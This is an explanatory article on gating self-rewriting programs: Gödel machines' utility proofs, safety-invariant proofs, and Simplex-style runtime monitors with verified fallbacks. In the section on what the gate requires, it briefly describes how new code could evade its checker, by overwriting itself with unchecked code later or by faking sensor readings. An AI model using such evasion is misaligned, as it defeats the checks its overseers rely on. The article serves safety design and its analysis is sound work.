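# Proving that self-rewrites preserve safety instead of proving that they increase utility

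## What must a Gödel machine prove before it rewrites itself?

A Gödel machine is a theoretical computer program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it will do over the rest of its lifetime. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula can refer to itself. A *rewrite* is any change that a system makes to its own code, parameters or decision procedure, and a *gate* is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite. The Gödel machine has a *utility-proof gate*, which accepts a rewrite only if there is a proof that it raises expected utility.

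This is a very demanding gate, because many changes that would help a system come with no proof that they help. A *safety-proof gate* would instead require proof only that a rewrite preserves stated safety constraints, and would leave the choice among safe rewrites to unproven rules of thumb. The advantages and disadvantages of this change depend on exactly what the original machine has to prove.

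### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber's machine has a single life of *T* time steps. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes the machine's internal state *s* and perhaps also the state of its environment, *Env*. The environment sends back inputs, and some of these count as reward. At any moment the goal is to maximise the reward still to come:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

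Here *r(τ)* is the reward at step *τ*, and *E* with the subscript *μ* is the expected value under a probability distribution *μ* that describes how the environment reacts. The designer does not need to know *μ*, only a set of distributions that contains it. The sum runs from the present step to the end of the machine's life, so time spent searching for proofs reduces utility if the machine could have earned reward during that time. Schmidhuber also allows other utility functions, such as worst-case reward, if they can be written formally.

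The initial software has two parts, which share the machine's time. The initial policy is a probably mediocre program for dealing with the environment, such as a standard algorithm that learns from reward. The proof searcher generates pairs, each containing a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof about that program. Once the searcher completes a proof of the right form, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite the policy, the proof searcher or both.

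A Gödel machine uses proofs rather than trials to evaluate rewrites because it has only one lifetime. The value of a way of behaving can depend on everything that happens up to step *T*, so a full trial of one candidate would take the whole lifetime and leave no time to apply the result. A proof can establish how a candidate compares without running it.

Proofs need premises, and the designer writes these into the initial software as axioms:

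- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms fix which inputs count as reward or punishment (a robot bumping into an obstacle, say) and what each computation and each action costs.
- Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond. They may be loose, admitting any computable distribution, or so tight that the environment is fully predictable.
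- Initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at the first step, including the initial software itself.

Further axioms supply the utility function, arithmetic and probability theory. Software can contain a complete description of itself, and Schmidhuber points to programs that print their own source code as examples. This self-description allows proofs about what the proof searcher will do later.

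The proof searcher runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, rather than listing all possible proofs in order of length. It gives each program a share of time according to a fixed initial weighting. Schmidhuber restricts the instructions that can alter a proof so that none can insert an invalid line. This makes checking a proof trivial, so the only difficulty is finding one.

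### The target theorem

The formula that opens the gate is the *target theorem*. In words: the utility of switching to *switchprog* now exceeds the utility of leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber writes it as

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

*Switchbit* is a single bit of memory that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 makes the machine run *switchprog*. The notation *s* ⊕ means the state *s* with that bit set to the value shown, so both sides describe the same machine at the same moment in the same environment, except for that bit. The time *t₁* is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If too little time remains before *t₁*, the machine does not switch.

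To prove this inequality, the machine only has to show which utility is larger, which is sometimes easy. It doesn't have to compute either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, the comparison may have a short proof. In Schmidhuber's other easy case, the initial policy has a very long set-up phase that earns no reward, in an environment where pressing a lever gives a reward every time. A proof of a few lines is enough to show that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

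The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, already counts improvements the machine may make later. If the machine leaves its code as it is, the proof searcher in that code keeps running and may still replace the present policy with a better one.

Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 10 units of reward a day. If its code is left as it is, after ten days its searcher will find and install a rewrite that earns 20 units a day, so leaving the code alone has a utility of 10 × 10 + 90 × 20 = 1,900. A candidate rewrite that raises earnings to 11 units a day at once but erases the searcher has a utility of 100 × 11 = 1,100. Its target theorem is therefore false, even though it would raise earnings immediately. If the candidate left the searcher untouched, its utility would be 10 × 11 + 90 × 20 = 1,910, and its target theorem would be true.

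Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows almost at once. Given a formal utility function and consistent axioms, any rewrite that the machine makes because it has proved a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof compares switching now with continuing to search, which covers every candidate that could turn up later, possibly infinitely many. If one of them were worth waiting for, continuing to search would have at least as much utility as switching, and the target theorem would not hold. So the machine cannot get stuck by accepting the first small gain it finds.

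"Global" is a strong word for this theorem, which compares a rewrite only with whatever this searcher would go on to find from these axioms. It does not show that the rewrite is better than every possible program, or that the machine will ever rewrite anything. The theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware, so the guarantee applies to the actual machine only if the axioms are true of it.

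The target theorem also covers later rewrites, a property that any weaker gate will have to do without or replace. A rewrite may install a new searcher with a new acceptance rule, and that searcher may make further rewrites. These affect future reward, which is already on the left-hand side of the inequality, so a proof about the first rewrite also accounts for the expected effect of the later ones. Similarly, the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better by the current one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) used a general model of self-modifying agents and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges the future by the current utility function. The target theorem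 contains both conditions.

It also explains why target theorems are hard to prove. A proof has to compare two entire futures, including discoveries that nobody has made yet.

Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥" in the utility comparison. The machine then changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not lower utility, and the optimality theorem holds with "at least as high" in place of "higher". Even in this version, the machine must compare utilities over its whole remaining life, whereas the theorem required by a safety-proof gate need not mention utility.

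### What formal proof can and cannot reach

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a mechanical procedure can check their use. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a system as *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves the statement or its negation.

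Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in it. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Both results concern provability *in a given system*. A statement with no proof in one system trivially has a proof in the system that adds it as an axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. But the enlarged system is also incomplete, and so is every further enlargement whose axioms a machine can recognise.

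Soundness and completeness have a related meaning for gates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate on self-updates as sound if it accepts only genuine improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. More generally, a sound gate accepts only rewrites that have the property it checks, and a complete gate accepts every rewrite that has it. The Gödel machine's gate is sound as long as its axioms and rules are sound, but it is far from complete.

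Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, limits what even a cleverer gate can do: no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given nontrivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any program computes squares. To find out whether a program *a* halts on input *i*, we could build a new program that first runs *a* on *i* and then squares its own input. The new program computes squares exactly if *a* halts on *i*, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. Moser and colleagues note that their own impossibility result, when applied to a gate on single updates, is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

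Rice's theorem does not rule out a gate that proves the property for some programs and rejects the rest, which is what a Gödel machine does. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions over infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is true but doesn't help much. A finite lifetime may make a question decidable in principle by checking every case, but the checking may still take far longer than that lifetime.

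### Three reasons for a missing proof

If its proof system is sound, a Gödel machine cannot prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, so it correctly refuses the rewrite. A refusal is a loss only when the rewrite would have helped. Schmidhuber concedes that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove. Such a proof can be missing for three reasons.

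**No proof exists.** The target theorem is true, but it doesn't follow from the machine's axioms or from any further axioms anyone would have reason to accept. Schmidhuber observes that one can construct pathological environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem, and *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) refers to Rice's theorem in this connection.

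**The axioms are too weak.** A proof would exist if the designer had put more knowledge into them. This is probably usual for systems that learn. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running software. More tools may not help the agent, even though they seem certain to, because their effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task. Nobody has axioms from which to derive that effect.

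The searcher can run out of time before it finds a proof that exists in the machine's own system. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal in that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof technique, but that factor can be enormous. If the language has ten equally likely instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the factor is about 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, 10²⁰ steps take about 3,000 years. The machine can speed up its searcher, but only after the slow searcher has found a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

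The three cases look the same to someone watching the search. A procedure can list everything that a formal system proves, but for systems this strong, no procedure can decide in general whether a given formula will ever appear on the list. If a search has found no proof so far, it may be about to find one, or no proof may exist.

Schmidhuber replies that these limits should not worry anyone, since without a proof of a rewrite's utility "humans cannot do much either". That is fair as a remark about proof but hard to accept as one about improvement. Engineers who lack a proof run an experiment and keep what seems to work, and most software has improved that way. A Gödel machine can also experiment and use its observations as established facts in its proofs. But this evidence can justify a rewrite only if the axioms allow a proof to derive a statement about expected utility from it, and weak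 axioms will not.

Ten years after the design appeared, the researcher Bas Steunebrink said that building a Gödel machine was still "ongoing work" (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). The self-improving coding agents of 2025 and later use benchmark tests instead of proofs. Zhang and colleagues, who consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, let an agent edit its own code and scored each new version on programming tasks. Performance on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, judge a version by its descendants' test results as well as its own, because they found that a high-scoring version can have unproductive descendants.

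## What is proved when a rewrite only has to preserve safety?

A safety-proof gate requires no proof about utility, so the *proposer*, which suggests rewrites, can be a language model, an evolutionary search or anything else that produces code. Nobody has to justify its choice of one rewrite over another.

The constraints that the gate checks must be *safety properties*. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The robot never runs out of charge away from its charger" is a safety property. "The robot eventually delivers every parcel" is not, because however long a parcel has waited, the robot may still deliver it.

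### A robot that has to get home

A delivery robot works in a long corridor with a charger at one end. It is *x* steps from the charger and has *b* units of charge. Each step in either direction uses 1 unit. The robot hands over parcels as it moves and stops only at the charger, where it refills its battery. The bad event is an empty battery in the corridor, that is, *b* = 0 with *x* > 0.

The proof has to exclude states from which the robot cannot avoid breaking the rule, as well as states in which it has already broken it. With *x* = 6 and *b* = 1, for example, the robot has not broken the rule, but its next step will leave it in the corridor with an empty battery, whichever way it goes. The proof excludes both kinds of state with a *safety invariant*, a condition on states that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad event. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof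 Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes, in describing how programmers verify protocols by hand, that the invariant is usually stronger than the safety property.

The robot's invariant is *b* ≥ *x*, which means that it always has enough charge to get home. The proof is short:

- At the charger *x* = 0, and *b* cannot be negative, so the invariant holds at the start and after every refill.
- A step home turns (*x*, *b*) into (*x* − 1, *b* − 1). Both numbers fall by 1, so if *b* ≥ *x* before the step, the same is true after it.
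- A step outward turns (*x*, *b*) into (*x* + 1, *b* − 1). The invariant then requires *b* − 1 ≥ *x* + 1, so the robot may step outward only when *b* ≥ *x* + 2.
- Whenever *x* > 0, the invariant gives *b* ≥ *x* > 0, so the battery is not empty.

At *x* = 6 and *b* = 9, the rule allows a step outward because 9 ≥ 8. The robot is then at *x* = 7 with *b* = 8. Another step outward would take it to *x* = 8 with *b* = 7, one unit short of what it needs to get back to the charger, so the rule forbids that step. The robot turns round and reaches the charger seven steps later with 1 unit left.

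The robot can always return home from a state that satisfies the invariant. Each step home preserves *b* ≥ *x* and brings the robot one step closer, so it arrives after exactly *x* steps. This makes going home a suitable *fallback*, a simple, verified behaviour that takes over when the rule refuses a proposed action. The rule can be part of the planner's code, or a separate check can apply it at run time.

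### What the gate requires of new code

The same pattern works for any program. Let *s* be the complete state of the machine and the relevant part of its environment, and write *s* → *s′* if the new code can lead from *s* to *s′* in one step, for some response of the environment that the axioms allow. If *s₀* is the state in which the new code takes over, the gate requires proofs of three formulas:

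$$I(s_0) \qquad\quad I(s) \wedge (s \to s') \Rightarrow I(s') \qquad\quad I(s) \Rightarrow \neg\, Bad(s)$$

The invariant *I* holds when the new code takes over, no step of the new code can break it, and no state that satisfies it is bad. The safety constraints and the model of the machine and environment used in these proofs together form the *specification*.

This kind of inductive proof is very general. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls it the most basic component of the safety proofs it studies, and shows how to convert more elaborate proofs back into a single invariant. The paper deals with systems that have fixed rules for moving from state to state, so applying the method to a machine that rewrites itself is an inference, and it depends on treating the machine's code as part of its state.

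The new code must also be unable to bypass or alter the gate. A planner could obey the outward rule until noon and then overwrite itself with an unchecked program. Or it could overwrite the memory that holds the battery reading, so that *b* ≥ *x* is true in memory while the real battery runs down. Because the code is part of the state, the invariant can cover both dangers by requiring that the gate and the sensor readings are intact and that the gate has accepted the running program. The proof then has to show that the new code preserves these conditions as well.

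A simpler way to protect the gate is to give the proposer no means of describing a change to it. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, built a runtime for AI agents in which the part that suggests policy changes can write only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category. Its language has no terms for the programs that judge the changes. Another invariant is that no action reaches the outside world without a single-use token issued by the control program for that action. Soni checked this invariant in all 291 reachable states of a small model, then deliberately added a bypass, which the checker found in four steps. This is useful evidence about the design, but the model covers only the coordination logic, not the learned components, and Soni wrote both the system and the tests.

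Whether the gate itself may change is a harder question. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed logical tools for verifying a system that can replace even its replacement mechanism while always satisfying a safety property. The argument below assumes that the gate does not change.

### From one rewrite to every later version

The proofs for single rewrites combine into a guarantee about all later versions. Version 0, the initial software, starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, and each of its steps preserves the invariant. The invariant therefore still holds if one of those steps hands control to version 1. The gate accepts version 1 only with a proof that its steps also preserve the invariant, so the invariant holds when version 1 hands over to version 2. The same argument applies from any version *n* to version *n* + 1. Since no state that satisfies the invariant is bad, no version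 ever causes the bad event.

If a system starts in a safe state, and every rule for changing it turns safe states into safe states, then the system is still safe after any finite sequence of these changes. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves essentially this result and includes a machine-checked version of the proof.

Handing over to a new planner counts as a step, and it can break the invariant. If installing the planner uses 2 units of charge, the robot needs *b* ≥ *x* + 2 before installation begins.

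Like the Gödel machine's guarantee, this one requires a sound logic and true axioms. If an axiom puts the cost of a step at 1 when it is really 2, the proof is valid but does not describe the actual robot.

If both conditions hold, safety does not depend on the number of rewrites. If the gate makes occasional mistakes, however, the probability that every accepted rewrite is safe falls as rewrites accumulate. For example, if each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe and getting past the gate, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 rewrites, and less than 1% after 500.

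*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) measured this problem on a simulated robot that has to avoid obstacles. Random changes to the robot's neural network left it safe about 19% of the time. A second neural network, trained on 200 examples as a gate to separate safe changes from unsafe ones, accepted on average 37% of the unsafe ones over 500 rounds. Retraining reduced this to 2%, but the retrained gate soon rejected every change, including the safe ones. Scrivens also tried a gate that uses a mathematical bound on how much a change of a given size can alter the robot's behaviour, and accepts only changes that are small enough. It accepted no unsafe changes in the tests. These results come from a single-author preprint on small controllers, but mistakes accumulate under any gate with a constant error rate.

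*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) distinguishes the "policy", a condition that each modification must meet, from the guarantee that emerges as modifications accumulate. In one example, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) can change its own rule for applying functions. The policy is that programs that worked before a change must give the same results after it. Amin's gate accepts a change that lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that this change meets the policy. The gate doesn't require proof that a change is useful.

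### Why expected utility is not a safety property

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It models an *execution* of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A *property* is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

A property *P* is a safety property if every execution *σ* outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

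$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here *σᵢ* is the first *i* states of *σ*, and *β* is any infinite sequence of states that could follow them. Once the robot has been in the corridor with an empty battery, nothing that happens later can undo that.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning *α* has some continuation *β* for which *αβ* is in *P*. Termination is an example, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "The robot delivers the parcel and never runs out of charge before then", delivering the parcel is the liveness part and not running out of charge is the safety part.

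A safety proof needs only an invariant, but a liveness proof also needs a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. The proof that the robot returns home uses both. The invariant *b* ≥ *x* shows that the battery will last, and the steady decrease of *x* shows that the robot will arrive. A gate that requires only a safety proof would therefore accept a planner that never leaves the charger.

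Alpern and Schneider do not discuss expected utility, but their definitions imply that a requirement on expected utility is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It isn't a property in their sense, because it depends on how probable the executions are, not only on which ones are possible. Suppose one program delivers a parcel with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and both have the same two possible executions, one a success and the other a failure. The programs then have exactly the same properties, but only the first meets the requirement that the expected number of deliveries be at least 0.5.

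The Gödel machine's requirement is even further from a safety property, because it compares two programs. Moser and colleagues make the same point about certifying improvement in general, saying that it concerns a relation between an agent and its proposed modification, while Rice's theorem is usually about single programs.

A designer can turn some performance targets into safety properties by setting a deadline. "At least four deliveries by midnight" is a safety property because if the machine has made only three by midnight, later deliveries can't undo the violation. But the machine has to prove that it will meet the target under every pattern of orders that its axioms allow. If the axioms allow a day with no orders, no planner can be proved to meet the target.

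### What each proof needs to know

The robot's present planner delivers 4 parcels a day. The proposer suggests two replacements. One groups parcels for neighbouring doors and would deliver 5 a day on average; the other makes a separate trip for each parcel and would deliver 3. Both step outward only when *b* ≥ *x* + 2 and otherwise head home, and neither can change the gate or the battery reading. The safety proof uses only these shared facts, so it covers both planners, and the gate accepts either one, even though the second would lower utility.

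A utility-proof gate should accept the planner that delivers 5 parcels, but the axioms so far describe a battery and a corridor. They contain nothing about customers. Suppose that the grouping planner delivers 6 parcels on days when neighbours order together and only 2 on other days, when it waits for groups that never form. If neighbours order together on a fraction *p* of days, its expected deliveries are

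$$6p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + 4p$$

This is more than 4 only if *p* > 1/2, and it equals 5 when *p* = 3/4. The machine therefore needs an axiom about demand from which it can derive that *p* > 1/2. Even a year of order records would not be enough without a further axiom linking past orders to future ones. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) observe that increased utility is difficult to prove in learning systems judged by noisy observations, and they replace the proof with a statistical certificate.

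The utility proof also has to consider what the machine would discover if it kept its present code. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that this can make the proof impossible. They began with a simpler agent that has a fallback, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests actions. The agent takes a suggested action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A Gödel machine's fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine, with a proof searcher that may find something better.

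Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that its searcher will later find a contradiction and use it to "prove" anything, including that it should install what happens to be the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than waiting. This seems too strong as a general claim. In Schmidhuber's lever example, pressing the lever now earns the maximum reward at every step, and even a perfect program found later could not recover the reward lost while waiting. But few real rewrites are so good that nothing found later could beat them.

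A safety proof avoids this problem as long as the gate stays in place. The machine does not need to predict what its proposer will suggest next, because each suggestion must pass the same gate.

| | Proof that a rewrite raises utility | Proof that a rewrite preserves safety |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Two futures, with and without the rewrite | The steps of the new code alone |
| Knowledge of the environment | A probability distribution, or a set that contains it | Limits on the worst the environment can do |
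| Later rewrites | The expected effect of whatever the searcher may find | Only that each must pass the gate |
| The robot's missing axiom | How often neighbours order together | None, if a step costs at most 1 unit |

Worst-case limits require less knowledge than probabilities, but they can restrict the robot more. If a step may use up to 2 units, for example because parts of the floor have thick carpet, the invariant becomes *b* ≥ 2*x*. The designer does not need to know how common carpet is. However, a robot that starts with 20 units and finds no carpet must now turn back at distance 6, while the original invariant would have let it reach distance 10.

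A proof that a rewrite increases expected utility does not necessarily show that the rewrite is safe. Suppose a new planner delivers 5 parcels a day but leaves the robot stranded one day in a thousand. If being stranded is as bad as losing 100 parcels, the new planner still has higher expected utility than the present one: 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. With suitable axioms, a utility-proof gate would accept this planner, but a safety-proof gate would refuse it. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a summary of a grant to the researcher Ramana Kumar, describes trust that a modified agent takes only safe actions as the minimum for knowing that the modification is an improvement. Higher expected utility guarantees this safety only if the utility function gives unsafe actions such low values that no gain can compensate for even a small chance of one.

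### When safety is no easier to prove

Rice's theorem also limits safety-proof gates. Suppose a planner first runs some program *a* while parked at the charger, then walks outward until its battery is empty. This planner is unsafe if and only if *a* halts. No algorithm can decide that for every program, so a sound gate must refuse some safe planners. The two delivery planners avoid this problem because they test *b* ≥ *x* + 2 immediately before each outward step. The proof can ignore the rest of the code, however complicated, provided it cannot interfere with the test, the battery reading or the gate.

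Some constraints remove the advantage of proving safety instead of increased utility. For example, an assistant might be required never to give advice that leaves anyone worse off ten years later. The harm would occur in someone's life rather than in the machine's memory, so the proof needs axioms about how people react to advice over ten years. Worst-case limits don't help, because a person could respond harmfully even to good advice. Under those limits, every version of the assistant that gives advice would fail, including the one already running.

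Proving instead that harm is unlikely requires a probability model of the people affected. "Worse off" also means worse off than without the advice, so the proof again has to compare two futures. This makes it about as hard as a utility proof. A constraint on the machine's own actions, such as never sending advice without a doctor's approval, is much easier to prove, but it guarantees only that a doctor approved the advice.

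*Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024), a sketch of a research programme, raises two more difficulties with such constraints. People may have to keep refining them as the system and the world change. The constraints may also hold only approximately. If they do, the induction over rewrites works only if something limits the total error. For example, if each rewrite may weaken a safeguard by 1%, about 70 rewrites can halve its strength, even though each met its own requirement.

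## How does the Simplex architecture keep an unverified controller safe?

Simplex is a design for control software in which a simple, verified program takes over from a complex, unverified one before the complex one can cause harm. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so engineers could replace a running system's control software without having to trust the new version.

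*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers found a way to improve yield and quality. The method worked in a pilot plant and needed only a small software change, but the factory never adopted it. The technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

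The standard protection against computer failure in critical systems was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. This doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains the same mistake. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new program is. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

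Simplex allows the old and new programs to give different outputs, as long as both keep the system within stated limits. A new program first runs alongside the old one, receiving the same kind of data and computing outputs that the system monitors but does not use. Once these outputs have settled, the system starts using them and turns the old program off. The system still needs protection after the switch, because a program that behaved well in the trial may fail later.

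Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it, though they don't say how many attempts there were. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

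### Three parts and a switching rule

A Simplex system has three main parts:

- The *advanced controller* is the program that engineers want to use. It may be new, very complex or a neural network, and nobody has verified it.
- The *baseline controller* is the fallback. It may perform poorly, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time.
- The *decision module* is a *monitor*, meaning verified code that checks each of the advanced controller's actions before it takes effect.

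The monitor lets an action through only if the next state is certain to be a *recoverable state*, one from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Otherwise the fallback acts. A state can be free of harm without being recoverable, as in the example of the delivery robot with too little charge to get home.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the set of recoverable states formally. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*, let *β*(*s*) be the action that the fallback would choose, and let *U* be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set for which

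$$s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \cap U = \emptyset$$

The monitor accepts an action *a* only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Suppose the system is now in *R*. If the monitor accepts the action, the next state is in *R* by this rule. If it refuses, the fallback acts, and the next state is in *R* by the definition. Being in *R* is therefore a safety invariant, and the proof uses no facts about the advanced controller.

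*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a simple example of the same idea. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, with a slow, verified program as backup. Verified code lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, regardless of how the fast program works.

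Control is harder to check than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. But a command can be safe without being right, so Simplex rejects only commands that might make the system unstable and, in Sha's words, gives the rest "the benefit of doubt". Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

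### How to compute the recoverable set

For simple machines, a formula may be enough. Phan and colleagues studied a simulated rover that steers between obstacles, with a fallback that begins by braking as hard as possible. From speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. It must also stay at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 metres because an obstacle might stick out between two of its distance sensors. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest sensor reading, in metres, is at least

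$$0.2 + \frac{v^2}{2a} + 0.01$$

The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared. At top speed it needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it must have 0.41 metres of clearance. At half that speed it needs only 0.26 metres of clearance. Before each action, the monitor simulates one time step of 0.1 seconds and checks that the rover would still have the clearance its speed requires.

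Few systems have such a convenient formula, so engineers often look instead for a *Lyapunov function*, a measure similar to energy that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If the measure starts below some level, it stays below it, so all the states below that level are recoverable, provided that none of them is unsafe. For a pendulum with four state variables, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *x* lists the angles and speeds and *P* is a matrix. The condition describes an ellipsoid, and an optimisation program looks for the largest one that fits inside the true recoverable set. Checking the condition takes less than a microsecond.

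An ellipsoid can leave out many recoverable states, because the true set may have an irregular shape. *Reachability analysis* can follow that shape more closely. It computes a region that contains every path the system could take from a given group of starting states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The method divides the possible positions and headings into cells. If every path from a cell stays within the limit and ends in a small ellipsoid already known to be stable, the method adds the cell to the recoverable set. Otherwise it splits the cell and repeats the check, up to a fixed number of splits. Analysing one version of the fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

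Both methods are conservative. If the monitor treats an unrecoverable state as recoverable, the fallback may take over too late, so engineers classify a state as recoverable only if they are sure it is. As a result, the system sometimes switches to the fallback unnecessarily. For example, suppose the rover's designers do not fully trust its brakes and assume half the deceleration, 0.8 metres per second squared. The clearance required at top speed rises from 0.41 to 0.61 metres. With 0.41 metres of clearance, the rover may travel at only 0.57 metres per second, even if its brakes work perfectly.

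### When nobody can verify the fallback

The cell method becomes impractical for large systems. A group of 15 aircraft, each with 16 state variables, has 240 variables in total, and splitting each variable's range in two would produce 2²⁴⁰ cells, or about 10⁷². Also, the best available fallback may be a neural network or an optimisation program that nobody knows how to verify.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore removed the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Their monitor always holds a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe forever. At each step:

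1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and continues with an escape manoeuvre.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe permanently, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan. The safety proof is again an induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. The proof holds whatever either controller does, but it requires an accurate model of the system and a safe initial plan.

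A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always lead to recoverable states, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. These conditions are ideal, and the optimisation programs that the paper uses for a group of robots, for example, do not always find the best solution.

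The F-16 study tested the design on simulated fighter aircraft spaced around a circle. The advanced controller commanded each one to fly to the opposite side, so all of them would have met in the middle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks handle two aircraft at a time, so each aircraft ran a copy for every other aircraft and followed the advisory for the closest one. The initial safe plan was for all the aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

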